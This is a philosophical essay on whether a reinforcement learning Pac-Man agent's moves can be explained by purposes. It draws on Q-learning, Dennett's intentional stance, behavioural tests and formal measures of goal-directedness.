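# Whether a reinforcement learning agent's actions can be explained by purposes when it has no concept of the game's rules

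## The Pac-Man agent and what a teleological explanation claims

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act from a number it receives after each action. Researchers have long tested agents on games, and Pac-Man is one of the most familiar. The player steers a yellow disc through a maze, eating pellets while four ghosts chase it. People often describe a trained agent's moves as they would a human player's, saying that it is going for the pellets or that it turned left to avoid the ghost. Yet nobody told the agent what a pellet or a ghost is, and in some positions its moves neither get it pellets nor help it avoid ghosts. Whether "it turned left to avoid the ghost" is a justified explanation depends partly on how these programs work and partly on what counts as an explanation. Philosophers have argued about explaining things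 by their purposes since Plato and Aristotle.

### How the agent learns and plays

Several of the agents discussed here come from university teaching. In *Teaching Introductory Artificial Intelligence with Pac-Man*, DeNero and Klein (2010) describe the classroom version of the game they built at UC Berkeley. They chose Pac-Man partly because objects moving on a grid fit the textbook definitions directly. Other universities have since copied and adapted their version.

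Those definitions start with the state, which is the situation at one moment. In *Decision Making Agent Searching for Markov Models in Near-Deterministic World* (2011), the state for Ms. Pac-Man, the game's sequel, includes the position and direction of each ghost, whether the ghosts are blue (and so edible) and for how long, whether a bonus fruit is present, and how many lives remain. The actions are joystick moves. The reward is the number the environment returns after each action, and training uses it to adjust the agent.

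The designer of an agent chooses the penalty for being caught by a ghost. In DTU's *Week 1*, a beginners' page from the Technical University of Denmark, the reward is −1 per step, +10 for a pellet, +500 for clearing the maze and −500 when a ghost eats Pac-Man. The course staff call this "an arbitrary choice". *Analysis of Agent Expertise in Ms. Pac-Man using Value-of-Information-based Policies* (2017) also subtracts 500 for a collision, so that the agent will learn to avoid ghosts early in training. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) subtracts 1,000. The arcade score has no such penalty. Ms. Pac-Man earns points for what she eats, from 10 for a pellet to 5,000 for a banana, and loses a life when a ghost catches her. For an agent trained on the arcade score alone, capture is therefore bad only because of the points it can no longer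 collect.

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into an action. To compare policies, one needs a measure of the reward still to come. Write $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$. The return is the sum of rewards from that step on,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The number $\gamma$, called the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 1$ they count in full. With $\gamma = 0.8$, a pellet ten steps away counts for about a tenth of its points. Chance enters the game too, so the theory works with an average. The Q-value of action $a$ in state $s$ is the expected return when the agent takes that action and then follows its policy $\pi$:

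$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \pi\right].$$

An agent with good Q-values needs nothing else in order to play. In each state it takes the action with the highest one.

It gets those values by correcting its own guesses. In Q-learning, the method that the Berkeley students implement, the agent takes an action, receives reward $r$, arrives in state $s'$, and shifts its old estimate part of the way towards what it has just found:

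$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

Suppose the estimate for "right" is 6, the move earns a pellet minus the penalty for taking a step ($r = 9$), and the best estimate in the next state is 3. Without discounting, the new target is 9 + 3 = 12. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.2, the estimate rises from 6 to 7.2. The rule doesn't mention pellets or ghosts. If a neural network replaces the table of estimates, training adjusts its weights to shrink the gap between estimate and target. Joel Woodfield, writing for the Australian Mathematical Sciences Institute (AMSI), describes a network whose outputs start out random and improve over millions of games.

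Q-learning is a model-free method, meaning the agent learns which actions lead to reward without learning to predict what the environment will do next. A model-based agent predicts the results of actions and uses those predictions to choose. The programmers' notes in University of Maryland's *learningAgents.py*, a file from the classroom game, make the same distinction. One agent computes Q-values from a model of the environment before it acts, while the Q-learner estimates them as it acts. Other model-based agents look ahead at every move. In Stanford's *Pac-Man*, a related assignment, students write a search agent that simulates its own moves and the ghosts' responses several turns ahead. The agent that computes Q-values beforehand makes no predictions during the game. Like the Q-learner, it chooses each move by looking up a value.

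Explanations of the agent's moves also have to distinguish training from play. In UC Berkeley's *Project 3* (2025), the agent plays 2,000 training games, during which it picks a random move 5 per cent of the time to explore. The program then sets both the learning rate and the exploration rate to zero, and from that point the policy only maps observations to actions. Points still accumulate, but they change nothing in the agent, and it would make the same moves if the scoreboard were off. Any reward cited in explaining a move in play therefore has to be a reward from past games or an estimate learned from them. In training, the Berkeley staff warn, the agent will occasionally step into a ghost at random, and such a step has no purpose.

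### What the explanation claims

A causal explanation of the left turn describes the events that led to it. The screen showed a certain pattern of pixels, the network computed a number for each direction, the number for "left" was the highest, and the program moved Pac-Man left. A teleological explanation gives the action's purpose, for example that the agent turned left in order to avoid the ghost. It refers to a result that would come after the action and may never happen, since the agent can turn left to avoid one ghost and run into another.

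The explanation claims both that going left tends to keep Pac-Man clear of the ghost and that the agent went left because of this. Without the second claim, the explanation would also fit a program that turned left at every junction. Such a program would sometimes shake off a ghost, but nobody would say that it had turned in order to do so. Most of the disagreement is over the "because" in the second claim, and the next four sections set out four views of what it requires. A purpose attribution, the claim that an agent acts for a stated purpose, can also be narrow or broad. "It turned left here to avoid the ghost" concerns one state, while "It avoids ghosts" concerns the agent in general, so a single state in which the agent heads for a ghost counts against the broad claim.

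The two kinds of explanation can be used together, as van Seijen and colleagues did. Their agent kept a separate value estimate for every pellet, fruit and ghost and added them up to choose a move. An early version's score rose to about 10,000 points and then fell. They wrote that the agent had become "easily scared by the ghosts" and therefore failed to finish levels. The mechanism was that when only a few pellets remained, the ghost terms outweighed the few positive terms left in the sum. The problem went away after they rescaled the point-earning part of the sum to lie between 0 and 1 and changed the weight on ghosts from −1,000 to −10. The word "scared" gives a fair idea of how the agent looked on screen, but an engineer would have needed the mechanism to know which number to change.

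Because of that difference, "justified" can mean two things here. An explanation may be justified because it is true, meaning that the agent really did turn left for that purpose, whatever having a purpose requires. Or it may be justified because it is useful, for example in helping a listener anticipate the agent's moves. A complete printout of the network's weights and activations would be true but almost useless to a player. "It avoids ghosts" may let the same player predict nearly every move in a familiar maze, even if the agent has no purposes at all. One research programme deliberately addresses only usefulness. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) aims to define mathematically what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, and leaves open whether a "true" agent would have to meet further conditions. That is a worthwhile project, but its success would not show that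 the explanation of the left turn is true.

### Four readings of "no concept of the rules"

People usually doubt the explanation because the agent has no concept of the game's rules. They mean at least four different things by this.

They may mean that nobody told the agent the rules. The standard example is the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned Atari games from the screen. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) reports using one network design with the same settings on seven games, not yet including Pac-Man, without any game-specific information. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that the network processed only the pixels and the game score. During training, the designers turned every gain in score into +1 and every loss into −1. When DQN was later trained on Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet and a banana therefore counted the same, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)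 points out that learning from such rewards is not the same as optimising the original score. DQN scored 2,311 points on that game, compared with 308 for random moves and 15,693 for a human. Other agents start with more help. Van Seijen and colleagues gave theirs a separate input channel for each ghost, so somebody had already sorted the screen into objects for it. Not having been told the rules is weak evidence that an agent has no concept of them, since many people learned Pac-Man just by playing it.

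A different objection is that the agent cannot predict what follows from an action. This is true of model-free agents by definition. A Q-value is a prediction of total reward and doesn't specify where the ghost will be two steps from now. The agent may correctly rate "left" above "right" without being able to predict what would happen in the game if it went right.

The complaint may instead be that nothing inside the agent represents ghosts across situations. This is true of one agent in the Berkeley assignment, which stores a separate Q-value for each action in each exact arrangement of the board and so can't apply what it learns in one arrangement to similar ones. On a very small maze it wins at least 90 per cent of its test games, and anyone watching would say that it avoids the ghost. On a slightly larger maze it probably loses every game, because, as the course staff explain, it has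 "no way to generalize that running into a ghost is bad".

An agent can avoid ghosts with even less than that. In the original Pac-Man the ghosts follow a complex but fixed route, so a player can beat them by memorising a sequence of moves, without observing anything. Van Seijen and colleagues exploited this weakness in a final experiment with Ms. Pac-Man, which behaved the same way each time under their test conditions. Their agent recorded any sequence of moves that cleared a level without a death and replayed it when that level came round again. It reached 999,990 points, the highest score the game can show. During a replay the agent dodges every ghost, but its moves come from the recording, which overrides any values the ghosts' positions would have produced. Woodfield's account for AMSI, by contrast, describes the trained network as sliding a "ghost detector" across the screen. A network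 might plausibly learn to do this, but experiments would have to show whether networks trained on pixels do contain anything of the sort.

The last reading is that the agent cannot apply a rule to a new case. George Mason University's *Project 3*, a copy of the Berkeley assignment, shows how an agent can get part of the way. Here the Q-value is a weighted sum of features,

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i f_i(s,a)\, w_i,$$

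where a feature might be the number of ghosts one step away. A weight that the agent learns in one corner of the maze then applies in every other corner. With features that the staff supply, the agent wins almost every game on larger mazes after 50 training games. A general response to ghosts is still not the rule about ghosts, which has an exception: after Pac-Man eats a power pellet, they are harmless for a while. *Building a Pac-Man Agent using Reinforcement Learning*, a student project, describes an agent that wins every game put in front of it and yet treats ghosts as bad even then. One should not read too much into this failure. The student proposes to add a bonus for eating harmless ghosts, so the agent may simply have had little to gain from learning the exception.

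The readings come apart, as a comparison of four agents makes clear.

| Agent | Received the rules | Predicts what follows from a move | Something stands for ghosts across boards | Copes with unseen boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search agent | Yes, as program code | Yes | Yes, in the game states it simulates | Yes |
| Q-learner with a table | No | No | No | No |
| Q-learner with features | No, but people chose the features | No | Yes | Largely |
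| Q-network trained on pixels | No | No | Open | Open |

The feature-based learner has a concept of ghosts in the sense that something in it stands for them, but it has no concept of the rules if that means being able to predict what a ghost will do. Anyone who argues that the agent has no purposes because it has "no concept" has to specify whether they mean that it lacks a representation or that it lacks the ability to predict.

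### One junction, worked through

An example with invented numbers shows how the purposes that people see relate to the quantity that the agent computes. Let a pellet bring +10, capture −50 and each step −1, with no discounting. The agent stands at a junction. To the right are two pellets, which it can eat in two steps, after which a ghost catches it with probability $p$. To the left is one pellet, also within two steps, and no danger. Play then stops. The two Q-values are

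$$Q(\text{right}) = 20 - 2 - 50p = 18 - 50p, \qquad Q(\text{left}) = 10 - 2 = 8.$$

When the ghost is far off and $p = 0.1$, right is worth 13 and left is worth 8. The agent goes right, and an onlooker says it is after the pellets. When the ghost is closer and $p = 0.4$, right is worth −2. The agent goes left, and the onlooker says it is avoiding the ghost. The switch comes at $p = 0.2$, where the two moves have equal value. The agent switches because the difference between these values changes sign, not because it changes from a pellet-seeking mode to a ghost-avoiding one.

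Suppose that, in the same game, one pellet is left, 70 steps away, and a ghost stands on the next square. Even if the ghost never interferes, fetching the pellet scores 10 − 70 = −60. Walking into the ghost scores −1 for the step and −50 for the capture, a total of −51, and ends the game. Waiting only lowers the score. The best action is therefore to walk into the ghost, as it would be for any last pellet more than 61 steps away. This move neither gets the agent a pellet nor keeps it away from a ghost, but it comes from the same calculation as the moves that seemed intended to do those things.

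(The example assumes that the agent's Q-values are exact. Learned policies may depart from the best policy, and a later section deals with what trained agents in fact respond to.)

The apparent purposes also depend on the reward values the designer chooses. If the designer changes the capture penalty from −50 to the Danish course's −500, going right at the junction with $p = 0.1$ is worth −32, so the agent turns left instead of right. In the state with the distant pellet, getting caught now loses the agent 501 points, so it sets off on the 70-step walk. The onlooker would report a more timid agent at the junction and a more determined one at the end of the game, though only one entry in the reward has changed.

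The walk into the ghost has a real counterpart, although in an agent that searches and does not learn. According to the Stanford assignment, this agent rushes at the nearest ghost in one small maze. It assumes that the ghosts will always make the move that is worst for it, concludes that capture is unavoidable, and ends the game as quickly as it can because each further step loses points. A second agent, which assumes that the ghosts move at random, tries to slip past them in the same maze and wins about half its games, while the first always loses. Both agents have the same reward, but their different predictions about the ghosts make one appear suicidal and the other appear to be trying to escape.

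The Pac-Man agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, and the philosopher Jonathan Bennett gives a reason to think that finding a single mechanism like this could count against explaining its moves by purposes. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations* he considers a chameleon that catches a fly with its tongue, which looks like the pursuit of a goal. If one simple mechanism turned out to link the fly's position to the tongue's movement, Bennett argues, thoughtful people would take this as evidence that the explanation by goals was wrong. But the chameleon's mechanism links a few facts about the fly to a few facts about the tongue, whereas the agent's Q-values at the junction reflect a trade-off between the pellets on each path and the path's length and risk of capture. Saying that the agent takes the highest value leaves out how it arrives at the values, and agents that make the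 same move can differ greatly in how they choose it. A replayed recording, a table with one entry per board and a weighted sum with a term for ghosts could all produce the same left turn.

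## The view that a reliable pattern of behaviour is enough

On the most permissive of the four views, an agent can turn left to avoid a ghost even if nothing in its network stands for ghosts. It only has to behave in the right pattern, which an observer can check by watching it play and changing the game. An influential version of this view came out of wartime engineering. Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*). They and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth then wrote *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), which proposed studying an object through its output, meaning any change it produces in its surroundings, and through the relation of that output to its input, meaning any outside event that modifies the object. In these terms, a homing torpedo behaves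 purposefully because signals from the target keep correcting its course, whether or not it has a concept of a target.

The philosophers Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel later developed the idea in terms of plasticity and persistence. Behaviour is plastic if the system reaches the same result from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if the system makes up for disturbances along the way. Both properties give a clear meaning to "because" in "it went left because that keeps it clear of the ghost", since the agent would have gone right if the ghost had come from the left.

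An observer could run these tests on the Pac-Man agents without looking inside them. The agent that replays a recording dodges every ghost as long as nothing changes, but it fails the test because it would keep to its recorded route and run into a ghost that someone moved into its path. The learner with weighted features would turn away wherever in the maze the ghost appeared. The learner that stores a separate value for every board passes on the tiny maze it knows and fails on a slightly larger one, so the observer can say only that it avoids the ghost in the tiny maze. The behavioural view is therefore stricter than it sounds, because it distinguishes agents that avoid ghosts from agents that merely don't meet them.

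A standard difficulty is that a marble in a bowl also seems to pass the test. It comes to rest at the bottom from any starting point and returns there after a nudge, yet nobody thinks it is trying to get there. Nagel's answer was that in a goal-directed system the disturbance and the correction must be independent of each other. They are not independent for the marble, because pushing it up the side of the bowl itself creates the force that brings it back. A ghost's approach exerts no such force on Pac-Man, and the same approach could be followed by any response, depending on the policy.

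### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's version adds beliefs. He calls it the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as rational and giving it beliefs and desires. Dennett, in *True Believers*, sets out a procedure that an observer could follow for the left turn:

1. Decide to treat the agent as rational.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it can observe. A ghost is two squares to the right, and no power pellet is in effect.
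3. Work out in the same way what it ought to want, which here is to eat pellets and not be caught.
4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true. It will go left.

Dennett holds that an agent really has the beliefs and desires an observer attributes to it, with nothing more required, if attributing them lets the observer reliably make correct predictions that would be hard to make otherwise.

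Dennett contrasts this with two other ways of predicting. An observer taking the physical stance would calculate the voltages in the computer that runs the agent. An observer taking the design stance would use knowledge of how the program works, for example by computing its Q-values. Both would predict the right move, but with far more work. In Dennett's favourite example, a chess computer, an observer who knows nothing about the machine's code ranks the 20 or 30 legal moves from wisest to most foolish and expects it to pick one of the top few.

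Dennett wants to claim that this is more than a convenient shortcut. He imagines a Martian who can predict human beings particle by particle and who competes with an Earthling. The Earthling hears only a woman's side of a telephone call, in which she repeats that her husband is bringing the boss home to dinner, and predicts that a car with two people in it will pull up within the hour. The Martian makes the same prediction after an enormous calculation and cannot understand how the Earthling managed it. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces the passage in which Dennett writes that there are patterns in human affairs that "impose themselves, not quite inexorably but with great ...". The husband might have taken another road or stopped for petrol, and the car would still have arrived. Like the Martian, an engineer who computed every Pac-Man move from the network's weights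 would get each move right, but she could still overlook that thousands of boards, with quite different pixels and activations, all end with Pac-Man further from the ghost.

In *Real Patterns* (1991) Dennett explained what makes such a pattern real. A pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than a bit-by-bit listing, even after one has paid for listing the exceptions. Take 1,000 junctions, each with a pellet on one side, left and right equally often. Listing the agent's turns takes 1,000 bits. If the agent took the pellet side 900 times, one can instead write "it goes for the pellet" and list the 100 exceptions, which takes about 470 bits plus a few for the rule. If it took the pellet side 600 times, the exceptions alone cost about 970 bits and the pattern has almost vanished. At 500 there is nothing left to describe. Exceptions therefore weaken a purpose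 attribution by degrees, and one bad move doesn't refute it. (How many exceptions a purpose survives is a matter for the section on partial fit.)

### When such an explanation is good enough

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) defends intentional explanations of systems that make or recommend decisions about people, such as a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. He argues that to judge whether a decision was justified, it is often enough to know what the system took to be the case and what it was aiming at, provided that the explanation is brief and predicts the system's outputs significantly better than chance.

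His argument begins with how people explain their decisions. When a council bans tall buildings, it explains that it wants to protect the amenity of nearby recreation grounds, and nobody asks to scan the councillors' brains, even though brains are at least as hard to read as neural networks. So if a machine takes over an official's role, the same kind of explanation should be enough unless there is some special reason to ask for more. Prediction matters because an explanation has to cite factors that actually influenced the outcome, and one could use those factors to predict the same outcome if events were replayed. But prediction alone isn't enough, because someone could run a copy of the system and predict every output without getting any closer to knowing why it behaves as it does.

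One of Zerilli's examples is a network that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because its training pictures usually showed wolves in snow. The explanation "It took the snow as a sign of a wolf" is short, lets people predict the network's mistakes, and gives them enough reason to reject the classification.

Zerilli confines himself to supervised systems, which learn from labelled examples, and he concedes that their goals are rather trivial. The risk tool's goal, for example, is to assign a risk score. He thinks a chess program is a better fit because there is a state that it works to reach. The same is true of the Pac-Man agent, so his defence carries over to it, but only for one of the two senses of "justified". He is asking whether the explanation helps people assess a decision, and he accepts that it may be highly idealised. He imagines a model that uses criminal history and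 age, both of which correlate with race, and an explanation that cites race instead. He calls this explanation "in some measure misleading" but still valuable if it predicts the scores. Similarly, if an agent steered by something that usually accompanies ghosts, "it avoids ghosts" would predict most of its moves but misidentify what it responds to.

He also lists cases where people need a deeper explanation, one that describes the design:

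- The intentional explanation doesn't predict reliably.
- The system is so simple that its output hardly counts as a decision.
- The system relies on a correlation that nobody can make sense of. A correlation between asthma and recovery from pneumonia looks absurd until one learns that hospitals treat asthmatics more aggressively, and sometimes no such background story is available.
- Somebody has to repair or improve the system.

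The engineers whose agent became "scared" of ghosts were in the last position, and what helped them was the list of weights.

### Measuring how well a purpose predicts

Zerilli points out that explaining behaviour is the reverse of predicting it. Reinforcement learning derives a policy from an objective and an environment, whereas explaining a policy means inferring the objective behind it, a problem known as inverse reinforcement learning. Two attempts to make the intentional stance precise adapt methods from that field.

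Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate how probable it is that an observed system is an agent. They call a system a device if one describes it directly by the output it gives for each input, and an agent if one describes it by the goal it optimises. Each hypothesis gives the observed moves some probability: $M_d$ if the system is a device, and $M_g$ if it is an agent. With even odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives

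$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{moves}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

They tried this in a small maze with four coloured balloons. The device hypothesis covered systems that react only to the square in front of them and to their own last move. The agent hypothesis covered systems that head for one of the balloons and make mistakes some proportion of the time. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each hypothesis assigned to the moves, so a lower number means a better explanation.

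| What the system did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Set off for one balloon, then went to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The journey to the blue balloon took nearly twice as long as necessary, but the calculation still favoured an agent because a device, which merely reacts, would have been very unlikely to reach it. The change of balloon counted in favour of an agent only because the calculation allowed for occasional changes of goal. Without that allowance, the agent's figure was 92.1, and the calculation would have favoured a device.

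The system that turned at walls is the one most like the Pac-Man agent that turns at ghosts. Orseau and colleagues remark that one may be tempted to say that the system wants to avoid walls, but that this impression fades once one has the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". Their calculation doesn't quite establish this, because the only goals it considered were the four balloons. It favoured the device over the hypothesis that the system was heading for a balloon, but didn't test the hypothesis that it was avoiding walls.

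MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, drop the device and ask how much better a goal predicts the agent's choices than random guessing does. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $\mathcal{U}$, which is a candidate goal in numerical form, it is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{\mathcal{U}}^{\text{maxent}}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathbf{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

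Here $D$ runs over the agent's decisions, $\mathbf{Pa}_D$ is what the agent observes when it makes one, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of actions open to it. The last term is the score for guessing among those actions with equal probability. The policies $\pi'$ are models of how something pursuing $\mathcal{U}$ might behave. For every attainable level of success, the set $\Pi_{\mathcal{U}}^{\text{maxent}}$ contains the most random policy that attains it, so an agent can count as pursuing the goal even if it does so clumsily. The measure uses whichever model best predicts the real agent.

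With a single choice the calculation is short. Let a pellet lie to the left or right of the agent with equal probability, and let the candidate utility be +1 for reaching it and −1 for missing it. The model policies then take the pellet side with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ says how rational the model is. At $\beta = 0$ it flips a coin, and as $\beta$ grows it takes the pellet side ever more reliably. Suppose the real agent takes the pellet side 9 times in 10. The best model has $\beta = \ln 3$, which makes $p = 0.9$, and the score is

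$$0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1 - \ln \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.325 + 0.693 \approx 0.37.$$

MEG is measured in nats, the counterpart of bits for natural logarithms. A score of 0.37 nats equals 0.53 bits, which is the saving per junction in the example of the 1,000 turns, so for a simple choice like this MEG measures how real the pattern is in Dennett's sense. In MacDermott and colleagues' worked example, a mouse that goes towards cheese 8 times in 10 scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A program that turned left at every junction would score zero for the goal of reaching the pellet, because it would find one only half the time.

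The measure has other properties that a purpose attribution should have. Doubling every reward, or adding a constant to it, does not change the score, and an agent scores zero for any goal that its actions cannot affect. A drawback is that an agent that takes the pellet side only 1 time in 10 also scores 0.37 for the pellet, because avoiding pellets that reliably is not accidental either. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative in such cases. They also measured policies in a windy grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge. The policies acted at random between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, and the scores fell towards zero as the randomness rose. They warn that the computation may be intractable in larger settings, and that it requires running various policies in the environment, so a film of the agent playing would not be enough.

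### Thermostats

The oldest objection to the behavioural view is that it attributes purposes to too many things. A thermostat brings a room to the set temperature from many starting points and corrects for an open window. It also passes the test of prediction, since we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder. According to this objection, if a thermostat has purposes, we learn little by finding that a Pac-Man agent has them too.

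Dennett accepts that the thermostat qualifies and denies that this makes the view trivial. The procedure can be applied to anything, but describing a lectern as wanting to stay where it is and believing that it is already there adds nothing, because everyone could already predict that it would stay put. The thermostat is a borderline case, as Orseau and colleagues argue, because the reactive description ("if temperature is below the command, start heating") and the description by its goal ("make sure the temperature is close to the command") are about equally simple. Their clear case for a description by goal is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays at a high level even without any search, simply by reacting to the board. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short.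 A Q-network that plays Pac-Man would be a similar case, since it also only reacts and has no known short mechanical description.

MEG has no such defence, because it compares predictions based on the goal only with random guessing. A thermostat that always switches correctly scores as highly per decision as a mouse that always finds the cheese. Excluding thermostats requires checking whether a simpler mechanical description would predict the behaviour equally well.

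Jonathan Bennett's "unity condition" requires this comparison. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different cues. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he argues that no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours, so "it wants food and does what it thinks will provide food" unites facts that would otherwise have nothing in common. For the thermostat, a single mechanism already explains every case.

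The condition surprisingly favours the learner that keeps a separate value for every board. Its entries for two different boards share no component that deals with ghosts, so in the tiny maze the purpose unites moves that the table leaves separate. The learner with weighted features meets the condition less well, because a single weight on "ghost one step away" accounts for much of its avoidance, which makes it more like the thermostat. Yet this is the learner that plainly contains something that stands for ghosts. Someone who thinks that purposes require concepts will take this as proof that the behavioural view ranks the two learners in the wrong order.

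Another worry is that the view seems to make an agent's purposes depend on observers' ignorance. Suppose researchers found a short rule inside the Q-network that produced all its ghost-avoiding moves. The agent would play as before, but the case for attributing a purpose to it would be weaker. Dennett can reply that the short description existed before anyone found it, so the discovery would show that the attribution had been less well supported than people thought. This reply defends the reality of the pattern, but the view also holds that the stance is right because it lets observers predict what they would otherwise miss, and what they would miss depends on what they know.

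### Several purposes for the same moves

A more serious problem is that different purposes can predict the same behaviour. If the pellet is on the left path and the ghost is on the right, "to get the pellet" and "to avoid the ghost" both predict a left turn. An observer can tell these two apart by trying other boards, such as one where the pellet lies beyond the ghost. Other pairs are harder to tell apart. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether MacDermott's mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, the whole cheese or some ingredient, to eat it now or to secure it for later. Adding a condition to a goal always produces another goal, and they see no general way to tell which one the animal has.

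One of MacDermott and colleagues' own experiments illustrates the problem. They enlarged the goal area in the windy grid from one square to as many as four and computed the best policy for each version. As the goal grew, the policy's score for the actual reward fell, because more policies would have done well and success was therefore weaker evidence of aiming at the reward. But the score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the policy headed for the nearest goal squares, and the narrower goal of reaching those squares predicted its moves better than the reward did. By the same reasoning, a Pac-Man agent that always went to the closest pellet would seem to want the closest pellet, even if it were rewarded equally for every pellet.

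They also prove that if an agent's decisions influence an outcome only through certain variables, the agent scores at least as high for those variables as for the outcome. In Pac-Man, moves affect the points only through what happens on the board, so some goal concerning the board will always predict the moves at least as well as any goal concerning points. Anyone trying to infer the agent's ultimate purpose from behaviour alone can therefore never find more support for "in order to score" than for the best explanation in terms of pellets and ghosts.

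In *Real Patterns*, Dennett accepts that two observers might attribute different beliefs to the same person and each predict well, erring in different places, with no deeper fact to make one of them right. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because a measurement shows only how well a system fits a chosen framework. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) defends a related position. The limitations that MacDermott and colleagues list for their own measure give these views some support. Their scores depend heavily on which variables one considers, and any policy that never varies its response gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing exactly the actions it performs.

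But the argument does not support so strong a conclusion. Observers choose which purposes to compare and over which range of boards, but they do not then choose the score, just as choosing to measure from Paris does not make a city's distance from it a matter of opinion. The argument does establish that "it turned left to avoid the ghost" has to be judged against another explanation. It can be plainly correct when compared with "it turned left because it always turns left", but it may have no advantage over "it turned left to stay more than two squares from the ghost", in which case the behavioural view gives no reason to prefer it.

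Another of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections is less convincing. They argue that if the maze contains no cheese, every strategy is equally good at getting it, so a mouse that wanders at random is indistinguishable from one that is looking for cheese, and the definition makes agents goal-directed towards anything they cannot affect. But under MacDermott and colleagues' theorem about goals that an agent cannot affect, the wandering mouse scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the theorem but answer that zero is also the highest score possible in that maze. However, MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence rather than performance, and a maze without cheese provides no evidence either way.

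Failures raise a different question. An agent that runs into a ghost may not have been avoiding it, or it may have been avoiding it badly. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the two by comparing what an agent achieves with what it could have achieved by making full use of its capabilities:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual return} - \text{return without using its capabilities}}{\text{return with full use of its capabilities} - \text{return without using them}}.$$

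Suppose random moves score 300 and an agent that sees only three squares ahead could score at most 2,000. If the agent scores 1,660, its goal-directedness is (1,660 − 300)/(2,000 − 300), or 0.8. Measured against a player without that limit who scores 15,000, its goal-directedness would be only 0.09, and it would look nearly aimless. The method was designed for agents that receive their task as part of their input, and it requires someone to measure the relevant capabilities separately. A Pac-Man agent receives no task, so an observer would first have to decide which goal to test it on.

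Someone taking the intentional stance can explain a failure by attributing a false belief. A player who walks into a ghost that she hadn't noticed was still trying to avoid ghosts. But an observer can defend any attributed purpose by inventing whatever belief would make the move sensible. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for independent evidence of the beliefs. Their agent was a language model navigating to a goal square on a grid. Mirroring or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its performance, so it passed something very like the plasticity test. It was also drawn to a key that opened nothing. It picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves in that setting were towards it.

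Arghal and colleagues then trained a second network to reconstruct, from the model's internal activations, a map of the grid as the model might represent it. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. This gives some support to the charitable reading that those moves were sensible steps on a mistaken map. However, some matches would occur by chance, since the agent had only four possible moves, and overall the real grid predicted its moves better than the map did. The experiment also did not show that the map guides the moves, because the model's choices did not change when Arghal and colleagues altered the activations they had used to reconstruct the map, one layer at a time.

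## The view that training or design gives the agent its purposes

Watching an agent play doesn't show how it came to play that way, and on a second view this history is what gives its moves their purposes. The left turn was for avoiding the ghost if the agent has the habit of turning left at such junctions because doing so kept it away from ghosts in training. Philosophers call this an etiological account, from the Greek word for cause. The best-known short version is Larry Wright's, from 1973. In his analysis, X is there in order to do Z if two conditions hold:

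1. X is there because it results in Z.
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped keep animals' ancestors alive. Animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, so hearts are for pumping. Teleological explanations seem to explain an action by a result that comes later and may never come. This analysis removes that oddity, because it explains the action by the result that the same behaviour had on earlier occasions.

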